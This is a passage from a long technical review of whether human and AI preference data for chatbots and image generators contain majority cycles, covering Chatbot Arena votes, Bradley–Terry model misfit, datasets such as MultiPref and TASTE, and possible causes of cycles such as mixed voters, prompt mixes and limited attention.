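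The formula also satisfies the moderate condition as long as every multiplier lies between 1 and 2. Suppose A scores highest, B second and C lowest. The log-odds of A over C are at least the sum of the A-B and B-C score gaps. The weaker of A's lead over B and B's lead over C is at most twice the smaller gap, so it can't exceed that sum.

The strong condition can fail, however. Let A and B be versions of one model, with A ahead by 0.5 on the log-odds scale before the multiplier, and let C be an unrelated model just 0.05 below B. With a multiplier of 1.37 for A and B, the formula predicts:

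- A beats B with 66%.
- B beats C with 51%.
- A beats C with 63%.

B beats C, but A beats B by a wider margin than it beats C. The majorities still give the order A, B, C. Similarly, in the Llama 3 case, the 70B model is ahead both in the direct votes and in the estimate from results against other opponents, and the two differ only in the margin.

The family effect also explains only part of the misfit. In the 2024 log, the variance of win rates around the fitted ones is 1.71 times what independent votes would produce, and the family multipliers seem to account for only about a tenth of the excess. A rough calculation from that ratio gives a typical gap of about two percentage points between a pair's underlying and fitted win rates, close to the size of Xing's misfit. The 2025 votes have a lower ratio, 1.13, but far fewer votes per pair, and they give about the same gap.

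Cycles might explain some of the remaining excess, but it could also arise without them. A company may update a model without changing its name, voters and their questions change over time, and repeat voters add scatter that an analysis assuming independent votes doesn't account for. Each of these would inflate the 1.71 even if voters had a consistent order of preference at every moment.

### Models that allow cycles predict votes no better

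If cycles were common and lopsided in Arena's votes, a model that can represent them should predict new votes better than Bradley–Terry does. A comparison on the votes used for fitting would be unfair, because extra parameters always improve that fit. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran three tests on votes that the models had not seen:

- a random fifth of the votes;
- all the votes on a fifth of the pairs, so that the models had to predict match-ups they had never seen;
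- later votes, with the models fitted to everything before a cut-off date and tested on the next tenth of the log.

One competitor was a general preference model, which gives each chatbot several numbers instead of one and combines them so that A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Another was the model from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, in which some pairs of chatbots can vary together. A third, following Xing, gave each pair its own multiplier. These models had to learn from the votes alone which pairs were unusual. The family correction instead used six extra parameters. Each kind of relative had one multiplier for lopsidedness and one for ties.

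Models were scored by log loss, which is lower when a model gave a higher probability to the actual vote. Plain Bradley–Terry, with an allowance for ties, has a log loss of about 1,050 millinats per vote (a millinat is a thousandth of a unit of natural-log loss). The flexible models improved on this by at most 0.2 millinats per vote, or about 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs. The family correction did better on the 2024 log, with gains of 0.96 millinats per vote on random votes, 1.13 on unseen pairs and 0.58 on later votes. Adding the six family parameters to the model that lets chatbots vary together gave a similar gain on random votes, which suggests that knowing the families in advance matters more than the choice of model.

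Most of the family correction's gain also comes from predicting ties. On random votes, terms for how often models from the same family tie account for 0.91 of the 0.96 millinats. The multipliers on the score differences improve predictions of who wins between these models by 0.29 millinats per decisive vote on random votes and 0.22 on unseen pairs. The team couldn't detect an improvement on later votes.

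The flexible models' failure to predict votes much better than Bradley–Terry is evidence against widespread, lopsided cycles. If true win rates differed from Bradley–Terry's by five percentage points on most pairs, in a pattern the general preference model could learn, that model would gain around 5 millinats per decisive vote over Bradley–Terry. A gain of 0.2 millinats means its predicted win rates are typically closer to the true ones by only about one percentage point.

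The test gives much weaker evidence about a few isolated cycles. Suppose three chatbots form a cycle of 52% majorities, and Bradley–Terry predicts 50% for each pair. A model that predicted the 52% majorities correctly would gain 0.8 millinats per decisive vote on those three pairs. If those pairs made up 1% of decisive votes, the average gain across all decisive votes would be 0.008 millinats, far too little to notice. The general preference model also describes all the match-ups with a few numbers per chatbot, so it could miss a cycle that follows no wider pattern.

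Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether a correction learned from old votes helps with new models. They estimated the family correction on the 2024 log and applied it unchanged to predict votes between related models in the 2025 set. The gain in predicting winners was 0.14 millinats per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, so the test was inconclusive. A clear result was unlikely because related models differ by only about half a unit of log-odds on average. With a difference that small, correcting a 10% error in the log-odds changes the predicted win rate by about one percentage point and improves prediction by about 0.3 millinats.

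### What changes on the leaderboard

The family correction hardly changes the order of the 129 chatbots. The rank correlation between the plain and corrected scores is 0.9999, where 1 means an identical order. Scores move by an average of 2.2 points on Arena's scale and by at most 8, and no two versions or sizes of a model swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so the correction affects only a small share of them.

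In the 2025 votes, a correction based on how similarly two models write changes scores by up to 21 points, about the same as the 20-point gap between first and fifth place on the November 2026 leaderboard. The largest changes are for models whose answers are unlike other models' answers, and these are not necessarily the leaders.

The 0.9999 correlation shows only that this correction leaves the ranking in place. Neither set of scores can represent a cycle, so the correlation is not evidence that the leaderboard agrees with voters' majorities.

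The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In the 2024 log, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Bakshi and colleagues simulated votes from their fitted model to compare two ways of estimating such a win rate. Using votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many votes the lab collected. Using direct votes between the two versions reduced the error to three points with about 260 votes and to 1.5 points with 1,000. The simulation assumes that the family effect is real and has the estimated size.

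### Cycles in the recorded win rates

Researchers have looked for actual cycles in smaller tables. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that separates clear winners from groups with no winner. For each pair of models, the method calculates a margin, the number of votes for one model minus the number for the other. It uses these margins to find the maximal lottery, a random choice among the models that no other choice beats on average. It then removes the models in that lottery and repeats these steps with the rest.

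If one model gets all the probability in the lottery, it beats or ties every remaining model. If several models share the probability, none of them beats all the others, so the remaining models include a cycle or a tie. The published examples include Arena data, but the paper's main chatbot example comes from AgentBench, a benchmark of eight tasks, where chatglm and t-bison-001 share a place in the ranking. The tasks serve as voters in that analysis, so the result isn't evidence about human preferences.

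On Arena data, the vote margins would also depend on how often the site paired two models. A 51% majority of 10,000 votes gives a margin of 200, ten times the margin from a 60% majority of 100 votes. The size of the margin doesn't change which model wins a pair, so a margin of one vote can create a cycle as easily as a margin of 200. It does change the probabilities in a shared lottery.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, wanted to find the best chatbot while paying for as few comparisons as possible. Their method requires a Condorcet winner, so they checked five tables of Arena votes, and all five had one. Three of the tables also had a cycle among the other models, though one of these may be an exact tie instead.

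| Arena votes | Condorcet winner | Cycle in the recorded win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Text conversations, 2023 | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy, unless the last pair tied exactly |
| Text, five newer models | Llama 4 Maverick | none |
| Questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Web search | PPL Reasoning Pro | none |
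| Image generation, eight models | model A | models B, D and C |

The old text conversations are most similar to the data in the other analyses. GPT-4 beats every other selected model, but the weak condition fails because RWKV-4-Raven-14B beats chatglm-6b and chatglm-6b beats gpt4all-13b-snoozy, but RWKV-4-Raven-14B doesn't beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. Either gpt4all-13b-snoozy beats RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which makes a majority cycle, or the pair splits exactly 50–50. The stronger conditions also fail, but that alone wouldn't imply a cycle.

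This release contains about 33,000 conversations and 20 models, an average of roughly 170 battles per pair before removing ties. Gharat and colleagues kept a set of models in which every pair had met at least once, so some win rates could be based on only a few votes. All three models in the possible cycle are early models, far weaker than GPT-4. Five weak models form ten groups of three, and if the models were evenly matched, an average of 2.5 of these groups would cycle by chance.

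The table for questions about images contains a definite cycle in the recorded votes. Most voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two of the models come from the same lab, but the family effect can't explain the cycle because a positive multiplier never reverses a majority.

For image generation, Gharat and colleagues report the win rates but label the models A to H, because Arena's updated leaderboard no longer showed the original figures. B beats D with a win rate of 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. All six pairs among B, C, D and E have win rates between 48% and 52%. Four evenly matched models form four groups of three, each with a one-in-four chance of being a cycle, so chance alone would produce one cycle on average.

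An analyst would need about 15,500 decisive votes between C and B alone to have an 80% chance of confirming the cycle of B, D and C, if the true majority is exactly 51%. The printed win rate is rounded, so the rate in the votes could be anywhere from 50.5% to 51.5%. A majority of 50.5% would require about four times as many votes.

The five-model text table shows that a ranking can conflict with a majority even without a cycle. The majorities put the models in a complete order, and the moderate condition holds. DeepSeek R1 beats DeepSeek V3 head to head, but its average win rate against the whole field is no higher than V3's. Xing's three-item example has the same pattern. If every pair had the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry would rank V3 level with R1 or above it.

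Gharat and colleagues describe violations of transitivity as "quite common in real-world preference data". This fairly describes the win rates in their tables. But they identified cycles from those win rates without testing whether the three majorities in each cycle would hold up with more votes, so the tables don't show how common cycles are in the preferences of Arena's users. The two tables without cycles don't answer that question either, since each covers only a few models and leaves out those without a published price.

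They also checked two datasets from GenAI Arena, a separate site for image and video generators. The video votes violate the weak condition for AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2 and T2VTurbo, while the image votes produce a complete order. Both datasets have a Condorcet winner. The same caution applies here about small margins and the failure to account for chance.

### The missing count of supported cycles

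None of these analyses corrects for chance and then counts the majority cycles that remain in the full Arena log. Xing tested all the loops together, Bakshi and colleagues tested families and predictions, and Gharat and colleagues looked for cycles but did not test their significance. The 2024 log is public, so anyone could do this count.

An analyst could find only some cycles in the log. If the analyst tests all 2,650 pairs and wants at most a 5% chance of any false majority, a pair with the average 430 votes needs a win rate above 60%. The pair of Llama 3 models, which has 7,797 votes, would need only about 52.4%. The count would therefore mostly cover heavily sampled models and miss cycles with small majorities among the others.

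Cycles are most likely with such small majorities. If true win rates typically differ from fitted ones by about two percentage points, the difference can reverse a majority only when the scores predict a result between 48% and 52%. On Arena's scale, that means two models within about 14 points of each other. In November 2026, the top fifteen text models spanned 34 points and formed 455 groups of three, many with gaps that small. The public log stops in August 2024 and the newer set in July 2025, so neither contains votes on the models now at the top.

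## What datasets of individual answers show

Arena's text votes can reveal cycles among models but not among answers to one prompt, because each pair of answers gets a single vote. Findings about models don't automatically carry over to answers. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that reward models have the same problem with close relatives as Arena's leaderboard. There is some reason to expect this, since the pairs that developers collect often contain two answers from the same model, which are the closest possible relatives. Testing for cycles among answers requires a different kind of data, which few datasets provide.

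### What a dataset needs

A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and people have to compare all three pairs. Each pair also needs several voters, because otherwise the "majority" is one person's opinion. The voters have to apply the same standard to all three pairs. If they judge answer A against answer B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness, the results can form a cycle even though nobody's overall preferences do.

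The smallest design that meets these conditions has three people each judge the same three pairs, which takes nine judgments per prompt. A developer could instead collect one judgment on each of nine prompts, which is probably better for training a reward model and may be why the design is rare.

Four judges are worse than three for finding majority cycles, because four people who rank three answers consistently and without ties can't produce one, as with the four-voter polls discussed earlier.

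The dataset should also record who cast each vote, because an analyst needs this to know what cycle rate to expect by chance. That rate is 5.6% when the same three people judge all three pairs and 25% when different people judge each pair.

### Which datasets qualify

The best-known datasets of human preferences between text answers mostly fail on one condition or another.

In Anthropic's HH dataset, the person having the conversation picks the better of two replies, so each pair has one voter. PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, has up to four answers to an opening prompt, but only the person who wrote the prompt scores them, and one person's numerical scores can't form a cycle. OpenAI's summarization feedback comes closer to showing majority cycles, because labelers compared several summaries of some Reddit posts in pairs. But most of those pairs have a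 single judgment, so a cycle among them would usually reflect individual opinions rather than majorities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the same limitation in many open datasets, where the annotators are diverse but each one rates a different set of answers.

MultiPref has several judges per pair but too few pairs per prompt. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. That is about two comparisons per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. However the comparisons are distributed, at most 2,569 prompts could have three. With four judges per comparison, a cycle on those prompts could arise only if some judges called ties or contradicted themselves, or if different people judged different pairs.

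*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) counts 41,844 judgments in MultiPref. That would have been enough for a better test for majority cycles, in which five people judged all three pairs among three answers for each of about 2,800 prompts.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, and three to five of them judged each pair of answers. But only two models answered each prompt, so there is only one pair to compare per prompt.

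| Dataset | Answers or pairs per prompt | People judging each pair | Can it show a majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | one pair at a time | one | no |
| PRISM | up to four answers | one | no |
| Summarization feedback | sometimes three or more answers | mostly one | rarely, if at all |
| MultiPref | about two pairs | four | very unlikely |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | one pair | three to five | no |

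These datasets show that people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Consistent voters must disagree to produce a majority cycle, but they can split 60–40 on every pair and still have a clear majority order.

Some papers report cycle rates for text answers, but their judges are AI models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), on long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are contradictions within a single judge's choices, not majority cycles. The paper also explains that three answers aren't always enough to test for a cycle, because if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can create one. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25%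 of all groups of three, and in a larger share if such groups are excluded. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also measures intransitivity on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, with versions of LLaMA3 as judges.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large set of preference pairs that people and AI models curated together, cites earlier work for the claim that human preferences are "often intransitive". It classifies roughly 75% of its pairs as objective and 74% as low in controversy, and places the cycles and conflicting labels mainly in the remaining quarter. This is a plausible guess, but the percentages describe types of task and don't measure the share of answers that form cycles.

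### Five designers and four images

The most useful measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), although it compares images rather than text. The team gave design briefs for posters, logos, flyers and similar work to four image generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. Professional designers then compared the four results in pairs without knowing which model had made which image.

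One group of five designers judged overall preference and four aspects of style, and another group of five judged overall preference and three aspects of how faithfully the image followed the brief. Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. All five designers in a group judged every prompt, and the criterion stayed the same for all six pairs of images. TASTE therefore meets the conditions above, apart from a complication in how the team processed the choices.

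For each prompt, the team checked whether the majorities among the four images contained any cycle. If five people ranked four images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have a cycle, and the rate was lower than that for every criterion. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Criterion | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% |
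| Style | Mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 11 | 13.8% |
| Style | Typography | 6 | 7.5% |
| Faithfulness | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% |
| Faithfulness | Colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3% |
| Faithfulness | Spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% |
| Faithfulness | Typography | 5 | 6.3% |

Zhu and colleagues tested each of the nine criteria separately, and only four had cycle rates significantly below the 21.1% expected from random rankings (visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and the two kinds of typography). The pooled evidence is much stronger. Together, the nine criteria had 84 cycles in 720 prompts, or 11.7%, while random rankings would have produced about 152, a difference of more than six standard errors.

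The differences between the criteria are less reliable, and they don't establish that designers agree on a consistent order for typography but not for spatial accuracy. If every criterion had the same true rate of 11.7%, samples of 80 prompts would vary about this much. A chi-squared test of that hypothesis gives a p-value of around 0.5.

One changed vote could also break any of these cycles. Each designer has a consistent ranking, so can side with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle. Five designers therefore supply at most ten votes for the three majorities, and each majority needs at least three, so at least two of them must be 3–2. Across all pairs in TASTE, 47% split 3–2, 36% split 4–1 and 17% were unanimous. The 11.7% is a rate for panels of five, which are too small to establish what designers in general prefer. Some of these cycles, perhaps most, could disappear with a larger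 panel.

Zhu and colleagues put the figures in context by running the same analysis on three other datasets, reduced to four items and five raters:

| Data | What people ranked | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 test set | photo-style images from four leading generators | 6.0% |
| Sushi | kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| TASTE, all criteria pooled | graphic designs | 11.7% |
| MovieLens | films | 14.6% |
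| Random rankings | | 21.1% |

In the HPSv2 test set, ten annotators ranked nine generated images for each of 400 prompts. The team used only the four generators with the best average ranks, because including much weaker ones would have made agreement look higher. It drew 20,000 samples of five annotators, but these come from the same 400 prompts, so the 6.0% is less precise than it would be with 20,000 independent samples.

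In the sushi data, about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the team drew random groups of four kinds and five people. The MovieLens figure needs more caution because its users rated films from 1 to 5. Many must have given two of the four films the same rating, so the cycle rate depends on how the analysis breaks ties. Breaking them at random would push the rate towards 21.1%.

Designers judging graphic design produce cycles about as often as people ranking food and less often than people rating films. Comparing designers with these groups is more informative than comparing them with random rankings, because almost any shared preference pushes the rate of cycles below the random baseline.

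### Whether a low rate rules out factions

Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude from the low rates that the designers have no factions. They argue that factions, each with its own consistent taste, would make cycles more common than under random ranking, while a weak shared order with individual variation would make them less common. They found no elevated rate on any criterion.

Two factions of raters, each sharing one ranking, produce no majority cycles, whatever the two rankings are. With an odd number of raters, one faction is larger. It wins every pair on which the factions disagree, and the vote is unanimous on the rest. The majority relation is therefore the larger faction's ranking, which has no cycle.

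Suppose three designers rank four images A > B > C > D and two rank them C > D > A > B. All five prefer A to B and C to D, and the other four pairs split 3–2 in favour of the larger group, so the majority order is A > B > C > D. A panel split into two factions, each with a single shared ranking, cannot have a majority cycle.

The paper's other two statistics don't identify such a panel either. One is the average rank correlation between designers (Kendall's $\tau$), which is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. In this example, four of the ten pairs of designers agree completely. The other six agree on two of the six image pairs and disagree on four, for a correlation of −⅓. The average is therefore

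$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 6 \times (-\tfrac{1}{3})}{10} = 0.2$$

The median in TASTE is also 0.2 for two of the nine criteria and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the rest. The average size of the majority is 73% in the example and between 72% and 77% in TASTE. A panel made up entirely of two factions can therefore resemble the real data on both measures.

The real panels aren't exactly like this, because two perfectly consistent factions of three and two would never split 4–1, and 36% of the pairs in TASTE did. Individual variation within the factions could account for those splits, but it would also create some cycles. For example, consider three voters ranking three options, drawn from a population where a quarter of people rank A > B > C, a quarter rank them in reverse, and the rest rank at random. They produce a cycle 2.8% of the time, half the 5.6% rate when everyone ranks at random. Noisy opposed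 factions would therefore produce a low but positive cycle rate, and so would a weak shared order.

Factions raise the cycle rate when their rankings are rotations of each other, such as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, as in the three-voter example near the start. With five raters split among these three rankings, the majorities cycle only if the groups have two, two and one members. Otherwise, one group has at least three members, and its ranking decides every pair. If each rater is equally likely to belong to each group, a cycle occurs 37% of the time.

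Two rotated factions with noise can also produce cycles slightly more often than random rankings do. If 30% of people hold A > B > C, 30% hold B > C > A, and 10% hold each of the other four rankings, three voters cycle 6.0% of the time instead of 5.6%. These cycles are possible because some of the noisy voters hold the third rotation, C > A > B.

TASTE's low rates are therefore good evidence against three similarly sized groups with rotated tastes on most prompts, but not against two groups, or one large group and several small ones.

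The distinction affects the paper's advice on training. Zhu and colleagues recommend a single model of the designers' combined preferences over one that learns several tastes separately, arguing that there are no factions. But if three designers consistently wanted one thing and two wanted another, a single model would mostly learn the preferences of the three, and checking for cycles would not reveal the split.

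Factions can be tested for more directly because the same five designers judged every prompt in their group. If there are factions, the same people should side with each other repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues computed how often each pair of designers agreed. In the style group, on each of the five criteria, the pair that agreed least included the same designer. In the other group, one designer was in that pair on three of the four criteria. The team sees these designers as outliers rather than evidence of factions. That may be right, but a designer with a stable minority taste would produce the same pattern. Asking such a designer to judge some prompts twice would help distinguish a different taste from careless judgments.

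### What the fitted rankings hide

The cycle rates in TASTE are calculated from rankings rather than directly from the designers' choices. For each designer and prompt, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices between the four images and ordered the images by their scores. This gives every designer a consistent ranking, even if the designer's own choices formed a cycle.

Suppose a designer compares four images and prefers A to the other three, B to C, C to D, and D to B. Each of B, C and D has one win, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. Any strict order among those three depends only on how ties are broken.

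Zhu and colleagues report no intransitive triples in the released data. If this refers to the fitted rankings, it is true by construction. If it refers to the original choices, it would mean that the designers never contradicted themselves in 14,400 groups of three images, which would be remarkable for close judgments of taste. The interface could also have prevented contradictions by skipping comparisons whose results followed from earlier choices. The paper says designers made all six comparisons for each prompt, but also that they continued "until their ranking was settled".

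The 21.1% baseline assumes that each rater has a consistent ranking. If raters instead chose at random on each pair, every majority would be a coin flip, and the chance of a cycle among four images would be 62.5%, because 40 of the 64 possible sets of results contain one. Fitting a ranking for each person before taking majorities removes this source of cycles, so the TASTE figures measure only cycles that arise from combining people's rankings. They can't show how many more the raw votes would contain.

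### The cycles built from UltraFeedback

The cycles among text answers that researchers use to test new preference models come from a different procedure. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback to build a dataset containing cycles. They wanted to show that their general preference model, the kind that Bakshi and colleagues tested on Arena votes, could represent them.

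UltraFeedback has several answers to each prompt, which GPT-4 rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Although these ratings came from an AI model, Zhang and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as the share of "correctly predicted human preferences".

They looked for three answers that formed a circle when the criterion changed from one comparison to the next. Their example compares A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and C with A on honesty again. These invented ratings would qualify:

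| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty, so the procedure records a cycle. But honesty alone gives the order C, A, B, helpfulness alone gives B, C, A, and weighing the two equally gives C, B, A. The cycle appears only because the procedure uses helpfulness for one comparison and honesty for the other two. Each criterion has numerical ratings, so neither a single criterion nor any fixed weighting of the criteria could produce a cycle.

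Cycles are also easy to find when the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. If three unrelated criteria, none with ties, each decided one of the three comparisons in a group of three answers, a quarter of such groups would form a cycle, even if every rating were accurate and everyone agreed with it. Real ratings of honesty and truthfulness presumably tend to go together, so the actual share is likely to be lower.

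The procedure produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many groups they searched, so these counts can't be turned into a rate. Even with that number, the rate would describe conflicts between AI ratings on different criteria, not majority cycles among people.

On these datasets, the general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A Bradley–Terry model could reach 66.7% at most, because no ranking can agree with more than two of the three results in a cycle. On three of the four datasets, it came within about five points of that limit. The paper's abstract compares the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, which is fair only for the remaining dataset, where accuracy was exactly 50.0%. The experiment shows that the general model can fit cycles in its training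 data, but not that human preference data contain cycles.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, follow the same procedure to test a model that adds a Bradley–Terry score to a component that can represent cycles. They choose three answers, each of which beats another of the three on a different criterion, and add a fourth that beats all three on every selected criterion. They call the data synthetic, and their description of the procedure doesn't include a count of the cycles.

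With four answers there are six comparisons, three involving the best answer and three within the cycle. The models first learned that the fourth answer was best, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75% because they got all three of its comparisons right and half of the other three right by chance. They then learned the cycle and approached 100%. Huang, Li and colleagues found that their combined model was quicker than the general preference model to learn which answer was best. These results don't show how often such cycles occur.

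They also trained the models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the best of several answers. With a small base model, their best version scored 57.6% and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%. With a larger one, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. These gains may not be evidence of cycles in the training data, because the cyclic part of the model may also be capturing some of the ordinary ranking, as Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge. The theory behind the split requires the numbers in the cyclic part to average zero across answers, but in one trained model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51.

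## What can cause a cycle or a Bradley–Terry misfit

Chance produces cycles when there are few votes, and those cycles disappear as votes accumulate. Other causes persist no matter how many people vote, and most of them can also make the Bradley–Terry model fit poorly without creating a cycle. These causes affect the data differently, so an analyst with the right records can often tell them apart.

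### Voters with different rankings

The best-known cause is that voters rank the outputs differently, even though each voter is consistent, as in the three-voter example near the start. This kind of cycle needs at least three different rankings among the voters.

Bradley–Terry can fail with much milder differences. Suppose all voters think A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. Half of them see a big gap between A and B but none between B and C, while the other half see no gap between A and B but a big one between B and C. Voters who see a big gap choose the better model 88% of the time.

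| Pair | First half | Second half | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| B over C | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| A over C | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Each half fits Bradley–Terry perfectly with its own scores, but the pooled votes don't fit. In the pooled votes, A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time each, so the model predicts that A beats C about 83% of the time, but A wins 88%.

Confirming that a cycle arises because voters have different rankings would require the same people to judge all three pairs. If this is the cause, each person's choices should rarely form a cycle, and sorting the voters by ranking should reveal at least three groups, each with a clear order. Arena's records are poorly suited to this test because the average voter casts only a few votes.

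### One judge who weighs different features in different pairs

A single person's choices can also form a cycle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky analysed a rule that can cause this. The person picks the option that is better on the most important feature, but if the options are nearly equal on that feature, the person decides by the next one. The car buyers who compared fuel economy before comfort followed a rule like this.

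Suppose a voter picks the more accurate of two chatbot answers, or the better-written one if their accuracy differs by only one point.

| Answer | Accuracy | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The voter prefers A to B and B to C for their writing, because the accuracy gaps are too small to matter. The voter then prefers C to A for its accuracy, because the two small gaps add up to one that does matter. Here the voter changes the criterion from one comparison to the next, whereas in the UltraFeedback datasets the researchers changed it.

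If every voter used this rule, all three majorities would be unanimous and the three win rates would add up to 300%. Voters with consistent rankings can produce a total of at most 200%. A cycle with a higher total would therefore be evidence that individuals contradict themselves, as long as each pair was judged by the same mix of people on the same mix of prompts. A lower total is compatible with both explanations. For example, three majorities of 52% add up to only 156%.

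A more direct check is to show one person all three pairs several times. Careless choices also produce cycles, but in both directions about equally often, whereas a voter who follows Tversky's rule would cycle in the same direction each time.

### A mix of prompts

Cycles can appear even if no two people ever disagree. Suppose everyone ranks the models A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on writing prompts, and C, A, B on mathematics prompts. If each topic supplies a third of the votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. The arithmetic is the same as for three voters who each hold one of these rankings.

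Each majority here combines two topics, so the cycle lasts as long as every topic has less than half of the votes. If coding rises to 60%, the pooled majorities follow the coding order and the cycle disappears. A leaderboard could gain or lose a cycle just because people ask different questions. Arena's mix of questions has already shifted towards coding.

To test this, an analyst can compute the majorities separately for each topic. If the prompt mix is responsible, each topic will have a consistent order, but the orders will differ between topics. Models do seem to have topic-specific strengths on Arena. After removing each model's overall strength, Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model tend to do better or worse than expected on the same topics. In the 2025 votes, the correlation was 0.34 higher between versions of the same model than between unrelated models.

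The effects of prompts and voters are hard to separate on Arena, because only the person who writes a prompt votes on its answers. If model A wins on coding prompts, everyone may think its code is better, or programmers may just like its style. Telling these apart requires several people to vote on the same answers.

### Different prompts or voters for different pairs

The topic example assumes that every pair of models gets the same mix of prompts. If the mix varies between pairs, two orders are enough for a cycle. Suppose that everyone ranks the models A, B, C on coding and C, B, A on writing. With any mix that is the same for all pairs, the more common topic decides every majority and no cycle can occur. But the pairs may differ:

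| Pair | Share of coding prompts | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% | A with 80% |
| B or C | 80% | B with 80% |
| C or A | 20% | C with 80% |

The win rates add up to 240%, so this cause can also push the total above the 200% limit. A total above 200% doesn't prove that individual voters are inconsistent unless the analyst has checked that the pairs had similar prompts and voters.

Timing can have the same effect. Suppose a company improves model B without changing its name. From best to worst, voters rank the models C, A, B before the update and B, C, A after it. If A met B only before the update and B met C only after it, the records show A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The cycle appears because the name "B" covers two different models, even though nobody's preferences changed.

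An analyst can check for these causes by weighting the votes so that every pair has the same mix of prompts, voters and dates. A cycle that disappears under the new weights came from the sampling. When Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the prompts, their family effect barely changed, because related and unrelated pairs already had similar prompts. Prompt mix is therefore unlikely to explain the family effect as a whole, but it could still explain a cycle among three particular models.

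### Limited attention

Xing proposes that the Arena misfit may come from voters noticing some differences more easily than others. The idea draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of examining evidence against the effort it takes. In the theory's standard form, a person starts with some leaning towards one option. The more cheaply the person can examine the evidence, the more the real difference between the options moves the choice. Xing turns this into a formula for the log-odds of answer $i$ over answer $j$:

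$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $R_i$ is the value the voter would give answer $i$ after reading it carefully. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$, which can't be negative, is large when the difference is easy to see. The term $\eta_{ij}$ is a default leaning unrelated to value, such as a habit of choosing the answer on the left. Xing presents the formula as an approximation motivated by the theory, not a strict consequence of it.

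If voters give equal attention to every pair and have no default leanings, the multiplier only rescales the values and Bradley–Terry fits exactly. Unequal attention breaks this exact fit and explains Xing's earlier example, where Bradley–Terry ranks B above A because most voters miss A's large advantage over C, while B's smaller advantage is obvious.

A result near 50–50 can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to see. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because the votes depend only on the product of the multiplier and the gap.

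Xing measured the multiplier directly using an older experiment in which the right answer was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The multiplier ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. In preference datasets, different people often judge different pairs, so differences like this would give the pairs different multipliers.

Response times also gave information about how much closer one bar was to the target than the other, while a single choice gave almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that labelling platforms record and release response times.

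The experiment shows that multipliers vary between people in a visual task, but it doesn't show that they vary between pairs of chatbots. Arena's votes include no measure of attention. Xing acknowledges that pooling over prompts and voters could also cause the Arena misfit.

### Sharper judgments between similar models

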